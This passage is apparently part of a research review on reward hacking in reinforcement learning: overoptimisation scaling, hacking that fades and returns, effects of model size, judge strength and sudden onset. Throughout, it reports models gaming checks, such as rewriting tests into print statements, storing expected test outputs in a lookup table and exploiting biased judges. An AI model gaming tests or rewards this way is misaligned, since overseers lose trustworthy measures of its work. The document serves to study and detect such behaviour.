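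This leads to a rule for how far to optimise: K should grow in line with log(pM). Since the divergence of best-of-n is about log n − 1, ten times as many comparisons justify about ten times as many samples. The rule does not give a starting value, because nobody knows p. With 10,000 comparisons, a p of 1 would allow an n of about 27,000, but a p of 0.01 would allow only about 270. Designers still have to find the turning point by testing, but they can then use the rule to estimate how far to extend the test when they retrain the reward model on more data.

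The returns on more data are small. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula over that range, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each proxy, they found the peak gold reward over values of n up to 8,192. A straight line in √log M accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in those peaks, and for about 95% to 96% when random noise changed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, a line in log M fitted about as well. They increased the number of comparisons by going from 2 prompts to 1,000, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so some of the improvement may be due to more varied prompts.

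The theory also does not explain why the gold reward falls. In the mathematical model, the gold reward reaches a plateau and stays there if the proxy makes ideal use of its comparisons. A decline must therefore come from proxy errors that are not due to a lack of data, which are the errors a stress test is meant to find. Aouad and colleagues approximated the ideal result of reinforcement learning by reweighting answers from the starting model, without training any policies. They leave tests with real training and human preferences to later work.

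### A quiet phase before the hacking returns

Hacking can also fade during training and then return. *From Rebound to Remedy* trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems for 200 steps, and found this pattern when the models could rewrite their own tests. In roughly the first ten steps, the models tried to hack but failed, because their rewritten tests still contained real checks that their own code did not pass. They then behaved honestly until about step 25, when they began hacking again by replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail. The pattern appeared in all five runs of each model. In evaluations after training, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of the time and Llama 78.9%.

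A designer who stopped the run at step 20 would have thought that the exploit was too hard or that training had removed it.

The quiet phase ended because honest solutions earned too little reward. When the researchers switched to easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, while Llama, which solved fewer, still went back to hacking. The researchers also capped the number of correct solutions that could count towards each update, at values from 50 down to 10 out of 256 attempts. Hacking returned sooner when the cap was lower. This is better evidence than the change in difficulty because it reduced the reward available for honest solutions without changing the problems.

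The training method helps explain why the scarcity of correct solutions matters so much. It compares 16 attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that none of the 16 attempts is correct. If only one attempt in such a group successfully rewrites the tests, it scores far above the rest and gets nearly all the reinforcement.

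When the hack rate is low, designers can look for two warning signs, a high rate of failed attempts at the exploit and a low rate of honest solutions. The hack rate counts only successes, so it would be low both while the models were failing to cheat and while they were working honestly. If a run has both signs, its designers should continue it well beyond the point where the hacking seems to have stopped.

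Extra training may change little when a model can earn plenty of reward honestly. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found less hacking on an easier set of coding problems, and doubled the runs from 400 steps to 800 to test whether hacking was just slow to develop. The hack rates barely changed. *ViCo* (2026), which trains a model to write code that reproduces a chart, ran a similar check by doubling training to 2,000 steps. The proxy reward and a separate AI judge's scores rose together, and after step 1,500 the judge's score fell only from 3.6 to 3.5.

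Doubling a run is nevertheless an arbitrary choice, and the time an exploit takes to appear varies widely. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained the same model by the same method against an AI judge deliberately biased to add 0.5 to the score of any answer with a certain feature, such as particular words, a fixed format or praise for itself. They tried four features on two sets of prompts, and hacking took hold in six of the eight combinations, at steps 68, 91, 116, 301, 460 and 478. They defined onset by the gap between the rewards and the spread of the feature, not by a 50% hack rate. If the planned run had been 60 steps long, doubling it would have exposed only three of the six exploits.

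How soon an exploit appeared depended on the prompts as well as the feature. The model began exploiting the bonus for particular words at step 116 on general instructions but at step 460 on medical questions. Wang and colleagues found that exploits tended to appear sooner when the feature already accompanied good answers early in training. Reinforcing good answers also made the feature more common, before the model had gained much from the bonus.

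In the other two combinations, the model never learned to collect the bonus, although the researchers had planted the flaw there too. Wang and colleagues suspect that the features were rare in those kinds of answers and that the model would have needed many more steps to find them. Designers who cannot run the extra steps could instead sample more answers per prompt during training, which Deng and colleagues found makes exploitation start earlier.

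## Whether larger language models exploit rewards more

Pan and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, so even the largest had learned nothing about traffic or epidemics beforehand. Language models learn from a vast amount of text before reinforcement learning, so a larger one usually starts out better at the task and may also have learned more ways to cheat. Which of these advantages matters more has varied between experiments. Larger language models have exploited a flawed reward more often than smaller ones, less often, or about equally often, depending on the reward and the models.

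### Two rewards where size made little difference

Gao and colleagues, whose overoptimisation curves appeared in the previous section, also compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. They trained both against the same small reward model, then repeated the comparison with a much larger one. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from training. But the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between the proxy and gold rewards was nearly equal.

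This was a surprise, because one might expect a larger policy to exploit the reward model sooner. Gao and colleagues suggest a possible explanation that treats training as reweighting the answers a policy already gives. With a KL penalty of strength λ, the ideal trained policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/λ), where r is the proxy reward. If the proxy overrates an answer by one point, the error multiplies that answer's relative probability by e^(1/λ), whatever the size of the policy. Both policies had first learned to imitate the same human-written answers. If the 6B policy differs only in imitating them more accurately, the same flawed reward should distort both policies similarly.

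Gao and colleagues caution that they tried only two policy sizes. Policies that differ fivefold in size could easily fall on the same side of a threshold, given that the networks in the nine-reward experiment differed in size by a factor of at least a hundred. The 6B policy also moved less far from its starting point than the smaller one in the same number of training steps. If both policies peak at the same KL divergence, the larger one needs more steps to get there. So a designer who trains a larger model for only as many steps as the planned one may be testing the reward less severely.

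A second comparison used rubrics, which list criteria for a good answer and give each a weight. An AI judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. If a medical answer meets criteria worth 5 and 3 but misses one worth 2, its reward is 0.8.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5 models of 7B, 14B and 32B parameters on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as a fairly weak judge. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria for which the policy had just begun to receive credit and calculated the share, by weight, that three stronger models unanimously rejected. At all three sizes, this share of undeserved credit rose from about 39% to about 64% during training.

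Larger policies therefore exploit a weak judge too, although size made some difference. The proxy reward ended at a similar level for all three policies, but the stronger models gave the larger ones higher marks, so the gap between the two rewards was smaller for larger policies. For example, if two policies both have a proxy reward of 0.8 and the stronger models would give one 0.5 and the other 0.6, the first has 0.3 of undeserved reward and the second has 0.2. The same share of their latest gains may still be undeserved.

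The stronger models also scored the policies highest at different points in training: step 250 for the 7B policy, step 200 for the 14B policy and step 400, the last checkpoint, for the 32B policy. These differences deserve little weight because Mahmoud and colleagues trained each size only once, and choosing the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward instead of the best one lowered the reference reward by less than 2%.

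The size comparison covers mistakes by the judge but not flaws in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three strongest models to compare a 7B policy's answers from before and after it was trained with a much better judge, GPT-OSS-120B. These models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, so longer answers could score higher. It remains unknown whether larger policies exploit this flaw more.

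### Less hacking at larger sizes

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found less hacking in larger models. The study trained four sizes of Qwen3-VL, which accepts images and text, to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. An outcome-only reward scored the form of the output and strongly favoured refusals. An answer-aware reward also checked for keywords from a reference answer. A much larger model then judged whether each answer from the trained models was a hack, and whether it was better or worse than the starting model's answer.

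| Model size | Hack rate, outcome-only reward | Hack rate, answer-aware reward | Worse than the starting model, answer-aware reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 40.0% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 35.3% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 41.7% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 26.4% |

Under both rewards, the hack rate fell by more than half from the smallest model to the largest. With the outcome-only reward, nearly all of the fall came before 8B, and going from 8B to 32B lowered the rate by less than one point. Training can still do widespread harm when the hack rate is low. The 32B model trained on the outcome-only reward gave worse answers than its starting version 54.9% of the time.

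The hack rate counts every hack in the trained model's answers, including faults the model may have had before reinforcement learning, so Yao and colleagues also measured the rate among answers whose proxy reward had risen during training. For the 32B model, this rate was higher than the overall hack rate under both rewards. Training still pushed the largest model towards hacks, even though it hacked less than the smaller ones. All four models come from one family, and an AI judge decided what counted as a hack, so the exact rates are less certain than the direction of the results.

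The benefit of size was less consistent in a harsher test. Yao and colleagues rewarded one exact refusal phrase with +5 and anything else with −1, and trained 2B, 4B and 8B models with three algorithms, GRPO, RLOO and DAPO. GRPO compares several attempts at the same prompt and divides the differences in reward by their spread. RLOO compares each attempt with the average of the others. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, sets separate limits on how far an update can raise or lower a probability.

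Only DAPO's hack rate fell steadily as model size increased, from 67.2% at 2B to 48.5% at 4B and 45.5% at 8B. Across the same sizes, the rate stayed between 48% and 53% with GRPO and between 67% and 68% with RLOO. DAPO therefore looked about as vulnerable as RLOO at 2B but had the lowest hack rate of the three at 8B. With RLOO, the share of harmless questions that the model handled worse than before training rose from 79.5% at 2B to 86.1% at 8B.

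Yao and colleagues attribute GRPO's resistance partly to the way it dilutes extreme rewards. If one attempt in eight contains the phrase, RLOO gives it an advantage of 5 − (−1), or 6. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so it gives that attempt about 2.6, and would still do so if the bonus were 50 instead of 5. A designer who changes both the algorithm and the model size could therefore confuse their effects.

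### More hacking at larger sizes, and the models' starting habits

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* used a single environment, in which the hack rate rose about eightfold from the smallest model to the largest. Results were more mixed in the arithmetic game of Khalifa and colleagues. Of the eight models they trained, which had 3B to 8B parameters, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat without any preparation. The smaller model was the one that cheated in the Instruct line, but in the Coder line it was the larger one.

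Khalifa and colleagues first trained the models on about 15,600 worked examples from o4-mini, a stronger model. About 1.2% of these examples, or some 190, contained cheating. During the reinforcement learning that followed, hack rates peaked at 80% to 90% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B but stayed below 20% for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Size alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, because Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated at all.

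The training method also differed by size. Khalifa and colleagues updated all the parameters of the 3B and 4B models but trained the 7B and 8B models with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a much smaller set of added ones. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the larger models cheated more because of their size or because of the training method.

Another experiment by Khalifa and colleagues suggests that the smaller models could cheat but did not tend to. The researchers made three new training sets of 2,000 examples each, with cheating in 5%, 10% or 20% of the examples. Llama-3.2-3B now reached a hack rate of about 80% with all three. The 5% set had only 100 examples of cheating, fewer than the original set, but they made up a larger share of the training data.

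The larger models' cheating also depended on the examples. When the researchers removed all cheating from the examples before training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its hack rate stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and it solved about 78% of the problems. With the cheating left in, its final hack rate was 96%. Fewer than 200 examples affected the outcome more than any difference in model size in the study.

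Models of similar size can also differ in how often they hack new tasks after training. After reinforcement learning on the arithmetic game, Khalifa and colleagues tested three models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Among the solutions that passed the visible tests, 41% of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's were hacks, compared with 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 17% for Qwen3-8B. Comparing a small model from one family with a large model from another would mix such differences with the effect of size.

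### Reasoning can bring an exploit forward

A model can also become stronger without extra parameters by reasoning at length before it answers. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) tested whether this makes reward hacking worse. They prepared two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one that writes out its thoughts before answering and one that answers directly. They trained both with a reward model that scores answers to ordinary requests, and added a bonus of half a standard deviation to the score of any response containing the word "absolutely".

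| Training step | Direct answers containing the word | Answers with reasoning containing the word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

With a threshold of 50%, onset came between steps 40 and 70 for the reasoning version and between steps 70 and 100 for the direct version. A test that stopped at step 70 would have shown five times as much hacking in the reasoning version as in the direct version, while a test that stopped at step 100 would have shown almost no difference. Bhaskar and colleagues do not establish why reasoning sped up the discovery. Onset varies between repeated runs, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

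Without the planted bonus, the two versions developed different habits. Training lengthened both versions' answers by about 170 words. The direct version added about seven bullet points per answer, compared with three for the reasoning version. The reasoning version more often praised its own answer or ended with an offer to keep the user engaged. Its share of answers containing self-praise rose by 22 percentage points, compared with 11 for the direct version. Designers who checked only for bullet points would have concluded that the reasoning version, the stronger of the two, exploited the reward less.

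### Testing finished models

The experiments above all trained models on a flawed reward. Other studies give a new task to finished models, which developers have already trained on many other rewards. These studies cannot show what would happen if a developer trained a larger model on a particular reward, because finished models differ not only in size but also in their data, their training and their developers' efforts to prevent cheating.

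*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a simple file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features and revise their programs until these passed. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the written instructions required. *SpecBench* measured reward hacking as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones.

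Nearly all the models passed almost all the visible tests. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, tended to have smaller gaps, but even the strongest models had some gap. Claude Code, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, had gaps of 43 to 48 percentage points under each of three search strategies. The gap at the 90th percentile also grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the task's reference program.

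A gap between visible and hidden test scores can come from cheating or from failing at a hard task. In one run, an agent assigned to write a C compiler first wrote a real one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure chose the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

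Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones because its commands did not share the information they needed. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking, but an honest programmer who lacked the skill could produce the same result. The smaller gaps in stronger models are therefore good evidence that those models write better programs, but weak evidence that they are less inclined to cheat.

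Zhao and colleagues also showed the agents tests that combined several features. The gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, so those agents had the skill to make the features work together but had mostly lacked the incentive. The gap on the C compiler task grew by 25 points, so better tests could widen the gap when the agent lacked the necessary skill.

Cheating is easier to identify when no honest solution exists, as in the contradictory coding tests of Zhong and colleagues. According to Khalifa and colleagues, leading models cheated up to 76% of the time on the more realistic versions of these tasks. So strong models do not reliably avoid cheating when they cannot succeed honestly.

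Finished models of the same size can also behave very differently. Zhao and colleagues cite a comparison from Thaman's benchmark in which reinforcement learning raised the exploit rate from 0.6% to 13.9%. Researchers who compare finished models without considering how they were trained could attribute such a difference to general capability.

### The strength of the judge

Developers who move to a larger policy often also upgrade the judge or reward model that scores it. This can hide the effect of the policy's size, because a better judge leaves fewer errors to exploit. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiments, the undeserved share of newly credited weight rose from 39% to 65% when GPT-4o-mini judged a 7B policy. It stayed between 15% and 21% when GPT-OSS-120B was the judge. Replacing the judge made a much bigger difference than replacing the 7B policy with a 32B one.

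Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained Qwen3 policies of 0.6B to 8B parameters to write stories, using judges of 0.6B to 14B that compared pairs of stories. A 32B model stood in for the true reward. Among judges that gave a verdict without reasoning, larger ones produced better 4B policies, and the improvement continued even when the judge was larger than the policy.

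A judge's accuracy on stored examples poorly predicted how well it would train a policy. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on pairs of human-written stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges without reasoning produced policies with a higher peak rating from the 32B model. The exception involved the smallest policy, so the best judge may depend on the policy's size.

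A 4B policy trained with a prepared 4B reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, this means that the 32B model would prefer the peak version's story to the later version's about 85% of the time. The prepared judge looked much better than an unprepared reasoning judge at the peak, but by step 460 the policy trained with the unprepared judge was slightly ahead, with a rating of 542.

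A stress-test run should keep the judge the developers plan to use. If they make both the policy and the judge larger, the run may show no exploits because the judge is better, and the developers would then learn little about the reward the planned policy will receive.

### What a stronger model can earn honestly

Some exploits replace honest work and others add to it, which may explain part of the conflict between these studies. A coding agent that rewrites its tests gains nothing on a problem it could have solved anyway. If this exploit always works, it raises the average reward from 0.2 to 1 for a model that solves 20% of its problems, but only from 0.9 to 1 for one that solves 90%. A bonus for the word "absolutely" adds as much to a good answer as to a bad one, so a better writer has just as much to gain from it.

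The results for exploits that add to honest work fit this account. Both versions of Llama-3.1-8B, with and without reasoning, eventually used the rewarded word almost every time. Policies of 7B, 14B and 32B collected undeserved rubric credit at similar, growing rates. Gao and colleagues' two policies also exploited their reward models to nearly the same extent.

When an exploit replaces honest work, succeeding at the task seems to make a model somewhat less likely to cheat. The best evidence is the rebound experiment from the previous section, in which hacking returned sooner when researchers limited how many correct solutions counted. The worked examples in the arithmetic game also support this. Khalifa and colleagues report that o4-mini could usually find a correct solution and occasionally cheated when it could not.

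But this protection is limited. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could solve about 78% of the arithmetic problems honestly, yet after seeing a few examples of cheating, it cheated even on problems it could solve. The exploit worked nearly every time, and the gain of about 22 percentage points was apparently enough to make the model switch. A stronger model is safe from this kind of exploit only if it hardly ever fails at the task or never tries the exploit.

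Larger models' ability to answer correctly also cannot explain all of the decline in hacking that Yao and colleagues found. Their outcome-only reward did not check whether an answer was correct, so larger models could not get more reward by being right. Yet the hack rate fell by 57% from 2B to 32B under that reward, slightly more than the 53% fall under the answer-aware reward. The larger models may have started with better behaviour, or they may have moved away from their starting behaviour more slowly, as Gao and colleagues' 6B policy did.

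A stress test with a stronger model may understate reward hacking because the model can do the task well enough without the exploit. A designer who planned to train the 2B image model but tested the outcome-only reward on the 32B model would have seen less than half the 2B model's hack rate. Harder tasks could partly correct for this. If the planned model solves half of its problems, the designer could choose problems that the stronger model also solves about half the time, so that both have a similar incentive to cheat. The harder tasks would have to keep the same exploit, or they would test a different reward.

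### Rate, gap and onset

Two studies of the same behaviour can disagree about the effect of model size because a hack rate depends on which attempts the researchers count. On the HumanEval problems, Khalifa and colleagues counted hacks only among solutions that passed the visible tests. They reasoned that a model that failed every test would otherwise have a hack rate of zero, even though it had shown no resistance to cheating.

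Suppose a weak model passes the visible tests in 10 of 100 attempts, 5 of them by cheating, and a strong model passes in 80 of 100, 10 of them by cheating. The strong model's hack rate among all attempts is 10%, twice the weak model's 5%. Its hack rate among passing attempts is 12.5%, a quarter of the weak model's 50%. The rate among all attempts shows how often each model cheats, while the rate among passing attempts shows how far one can trust a passing result.

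A gap between two rewards measures how much the proxy overstates the quality of the work, but it does not show why. Onset measures how quickly a model starts hacking, so it can differ greatly between two models that end up hacking equally often. In the nine-reward experiment, Pan and colleagues instead measured whether the true reward fell as the networks grew. The medical rubric would have passed that test, because the stronger models gave larger policies higher marks. But all three policies were collecting more and more undeserved credit, which a designer looking for flaws in the reward would want to know.

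A comparison of model sizes is easiest to interpret if the designers record honest successes, successful exploits and failed attempts to cheat separately, at several points in training. They can then calculate any of these measures and check whether a stronger model with a lower hack rate found fewer exploits or needed them less often.

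## How sudden the change is, and how to tell

Designers who test a reward on several weak agents hope to see problems developing before they reach the agent they plan to use. This works if the true reward falls gradually as agents get stronger, but not if it drops suddenly. Pan and colleagues report sudden drops, or phase transitions, for four of their nine proxies. A car stopping on the slip road is a different kind of behaviour from a car merging, but the published evidence doesn't show how suddenly one replaces the other as agents get stronger. Researchers have measured both fast and slow changes during language-model training.

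### Jumps between agents and jumps during training

The phase transitions that Pan and colleagues report are jumps between the finished policies of different agents, but a single agent can also jump during training. The coding models in *From Rebound to Remedy* did this after about step 25, when they went back to hacking with a method that worked. The researchers suggest that the honest phase between the two periods of hacking helped by teaching the models what kind of output would pass.

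A jump during training can also make a gradual effect of size look abrupt. Suppose that five agents of increasing size would discover the same exploit at steps 500, 450, 400, 350 and 300. If every run lasts 375 steps, only the two largest agents will be using the exploit at the end. True reward plotted against size would drop sharply between the third and fourth agents, although each increase in size brought the discovery forward by the same 50 steps. If the runs lasted 425 steps, the drop would be between the second and third. Designers who find a size threshold can therefore train for longer and see whether it moves.

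### Evidence from the nine-reward experiment

Pan and colleagues' evidence for the sharp drop in true reward is a set of plots of true reward against network size. Their evidence for the change in behaviour comes from watching the trained policies, and is clearest for the stopped car. The earlier restrictions in the COVID task may be only a difference of degree, since timing can shift by a day at a time, although Pan and colleagues list a phase transition there too.

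The plots would be more convincing with repeated runs. Pan and colleagues do not state how many random seeds they used for each size. A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the network's starting weights. If each point on a plot is a single run, a drop between two neighbouring sizes could be partly luck, as the repeated traffic runs by Laidlaw and colleagues suggest.

A gradual decline can also look sudden if the tested network sizes are too far apart. If each network is ten times the size of the one before it, a decline spread over a fivefold range of sizes could fall entirely between two of them.

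### Polynomaly

If smaller agents give no warning, designers need a way to check each new policy directly. Pan and colleagues built a benchmark for this, Polynomaly. A detector receives a trusted policy, a small network that behaves acceptably, and an unknown policy trained on the same proxy reward. The detector then gives the unknown policy an anomaly score, which should be higher if the policy is problematic.

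Each of the three simple detectors tested compares the probabilities that the two policies give to the possible actions in the same situations. They measure the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance, both of which are zero when the probabilities are identical. Two detectors average this difference over a rollout, and the third takes its range, the largest value minus the smallest.

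Each score below is an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen problematic policy gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Setting | Policies | Problematic | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Hellinger range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging road, misweighted reward | 10 | 7 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging road, speed measured only near the merge | 16 | 9 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
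| Merging road, average speed | 23 | 7 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, misweighted reward | 12 | 9 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, political cost left out | 13 | 6 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector's AUROC fell below 60% in at least one setting. With the average-speed reward, the two averaging detectors did little better than guessing, even though a person would immediately notice a car parked on a slip road. This is probably partly because two networks can choose quite different accelerations and both drive well, so a large difference from the trusted policy doesn't necessarily mean harm. The scores are also imprecise, because 7 problematic policies and 3 acceptable ones give only 21 pairs to compare, and a single pair changes the AUROC by almost 5 points.

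The labels also matter for the phase-transition claim. One of the researchers labelled every policy by comparing it with the others in its setting, so "problematic" means worse than those other policies rather than below a fixed standard.

These labels are also hard to reconcile with the results for the nine proxies. Pan and colleagues list one of the two misweighted traffic rewards as causing no fall in true reward as networks grow. This is probably the merging-road reward, which penalises acceleration too lightly. Yet they label most of the policies trained on misweighted rewards as problematic, both on the merging road and at the bottleneck, so the results conflict whichever reward they meant.

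Both results could be correct if bad policies turned up at every size, because the true reward would then show no trend. But the flat trend wouldn't mean that the policies were good. One would also expect bad policies at every size if luck mattered as much as size.

### Whether the score creates the jump

Researchers have had a similar dispute about language models. Some abilities, such as multi-digit arithmetic, seemed absent in small models and seemed to appear suddenly in large ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers.

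Suppose a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p, and the answer counts only if all L digits are right. If errors are independent, its accuracy is p^L. As p rises smoothly, accuracy on long answers stays near zero for a while and then climbs steeply. Schaeffer and colleagues scored the GPT-3 family's answers to two kinds of arithmetic problem by counting wrong digits instead of fully correct answers, and the sudden improvement became smooth. When they tested the models on more problems, even the smallest did better than chance.

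The researchers also created jumps on purpose. Small image-compressing networks reproduced pictures with steadily less error as they grew. But when the researchers counted only the pictures with an error below a cutoff, the ability to reproduce pictures seemed to appear suddenly.

The same could happen with an exploit. In the invented example below, rewriting a set of tests takes five correct edits, and each edit succeeds independently with the same probability. Designers count a model as hacking if at least half of its attempts to rewrite the tests succeed.

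| Chance that each edit is correct | Average number of correct edits | Hack rate | Classed as hacking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% | No |
| 60% | 3.0 | 8% | No |
| 70% | 3.5 | 17% | No |
| 80% | 4.0 | 33% | No |
| 90% | 4.5 | 59% | Yes |

The chance of a correct edit rises by 10 percentage points from each row to the next, but the classification changes only once. A small sample would make the change look even more abrupt, because the weakest model would have a 53% chance of producing no successful hacks in 20 attempts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general form of this effect, in which a hidden score rises smoothly with the logarithm of model size but researchers record only whether it exceeds a threshold.

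However, an attempt with four correct edits out of five earns no reward and does no harm, so the hack rate is still what designers care about, and its steep rise is real. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument matters here mainly because designers who count correct edits could predict the rise while successful hacks are still rare.

The objection is weaker against the motorway result, because travel time is not a pass-or-fail score and the behaviour itself changes in kind. Parking a car is a different behaviour from merging slightly more slowly, however the result is scored. Schaeffer and colleagues also say explicitly that they have not ruled out real jumps.

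Other researchers have found jumps that remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examines two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. Performance on both began to improve once a model's error in predicting text fell below a certain level. This threshold appeared in accuracy and in two continuous measures, including the probability that the model gave to the correct answer.

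A poorly chosen statistic can also hide a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues decided which abilities count as emergent using a score that divides the range of results by the size of a typical step. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points out that an ability on which four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below their cutoff. The range is 85 points and the typical step is 10, so the score is only 8.5, even though the last step is 70 points.

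### Luck between runs

A change in kind can be real without happening at a fixed model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to add numbers, using 200 random seeds for each size. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that could not. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

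The two groups still appeared when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so the pass-or-fail score had not created them. In a separate experiment on English grammar, models could learn either of two rules from the same ambiguous examples. With six layers, most of the 80 runs followed one rule consistently and some followed the other. This resembles the choice between merging and stopping, although none of these experiments involved reinforcement learning or a flawed reward.

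Luck could make a gradual change look like a threshold. Suppose that networks of five sizes, from smallest to largest, learn to stop the car with probabilities of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and a researcher trains one network of each size. There is a 57% chance that the results form a clean step, with every network below some size merging and every larger one stopping. The step could fall in any of four places, and repeating the experiment would often move it.

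Zhao and colleagues did find one abrupt change. No single-layer model learned to add the longer numbers, however wide it was, and successful runs first appeared at three layers. This minimum size was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. If exploits behave the same way, a designer who trains one network per size will usually see the exploit only at sizes where it is common, and may wrongly conclude that all smaller networks are safe.

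### Dating the onset within a run

A single language-model run produces thousands of outputs, so researchers can follow a change step by step. They still need a rule for when hacking begins, such as the 50% hack rate that Deng and colleagues use. In experiments with a deliberately biased AI judge, Wang and colleagues instead require two signs together: the average gap between the biased score and the score without the bias, and the share of top-scoring answers that visibly contain the feature the bias rewards.

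Wang and colleagues average both signs, the gap and the share, over five training steps to reduce noise. The gap must reach 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12, and the share must reach 15%, 20%, 25% or 30%, which makes twelve pairs of thresholds. Each pair gives a candidate onset. They take the most frequent candidate as the onset and report the range from the earliest to the latest. A narrow range means the change was sudden, because strict and lenient thresholds give nearly the same step.

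| Prompts | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Range of candidates | Width (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 46 |
| General instructions | Fixed format | 301 | 301–443 | 142 |
| General instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 14 |
| Medical questions | Warm tone | 68 | 68–79 | 11 |
| Medical questions | Particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 4 |
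| Medical questions | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 6 |

The same model, trained by the same method, changed within 4 steps in one run and over 142 steps in another. A change that started late could still be fast. With both sets of prompts, self-praise appeared after step 450 and then took hold quickly.

The slow change probably reflects a lack of skill. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model to produce each feature, it succeeded at least 95% of the time with the words, the tone and the self-praise, but only 66% of the time with the format, which required a strict three-part structure. If a model can't already produce the rewarded feature, it has to learn how before it can start producing it more often.

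Results with different bonus sizes support this explanation. Whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0, the share of answers with the fixed format took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%. But a larger bonus made some exploits start earlier. On medical questions, the onset for particular words moved from step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 to step 70 with 1.0.

Part of that shift may come from how the gap is defined. The gap equals the bonus multiplied by the share of answers that earn it, so a third of answers must earn the small bonus to produce a gap of 0.1, but only a tenth must earn the large one. Counting the answers directly avoids this problem, and the difference remains. The share of answers containing the rewarded words first reached 20% at step 139 with the small bonus and at step 80 with the large one.

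The definition also requires that people can recognise the rewarded feature. To check this, five of the researchers independently labelled 120 answers without knowing which stage of training they came from. Pairs of labellers agreed on 85% of the labels on average, and nearly all the disagreements were between neighbouring grades, such as "weak" and "dominant". This is good evidence that people can recognise the feature, but it does not confirm the exact step of onset.

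Outside such an experiment, designers don't know the bias in advance, so they have to find the feature as well as date its onset. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that reads training logs to do this. In one early trial, the agent mostly compared the first and last stages of training and put the onset at the final step, 631, when the reference onset was 116. In successful trials, the agent sampled the whole run coarsely, found where the feature was becoming more common, and then searched that part closely. Designers could do the same by hand if they have saved outputs from throughout the run.

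### What would establish a real threshold

An experiment on network size would need closely spaced sizes and many seeds. For example, designers could train 20 networks at each of 12 sizes, each 1.5 times the last, to cover almost a ninetyfold range in 240 runs. They would record the true reward of every run and the share of runs at each size that ended with the exploit.

The designers could then fit two models to the shares. In a stepped model, the share stays at one level up to some size and at another level beyond it. In a smooth model, the share follows an S-shaped curve. If the designers leave out some sizes when fitting, they can test which model better predicts the shares at those sizes.

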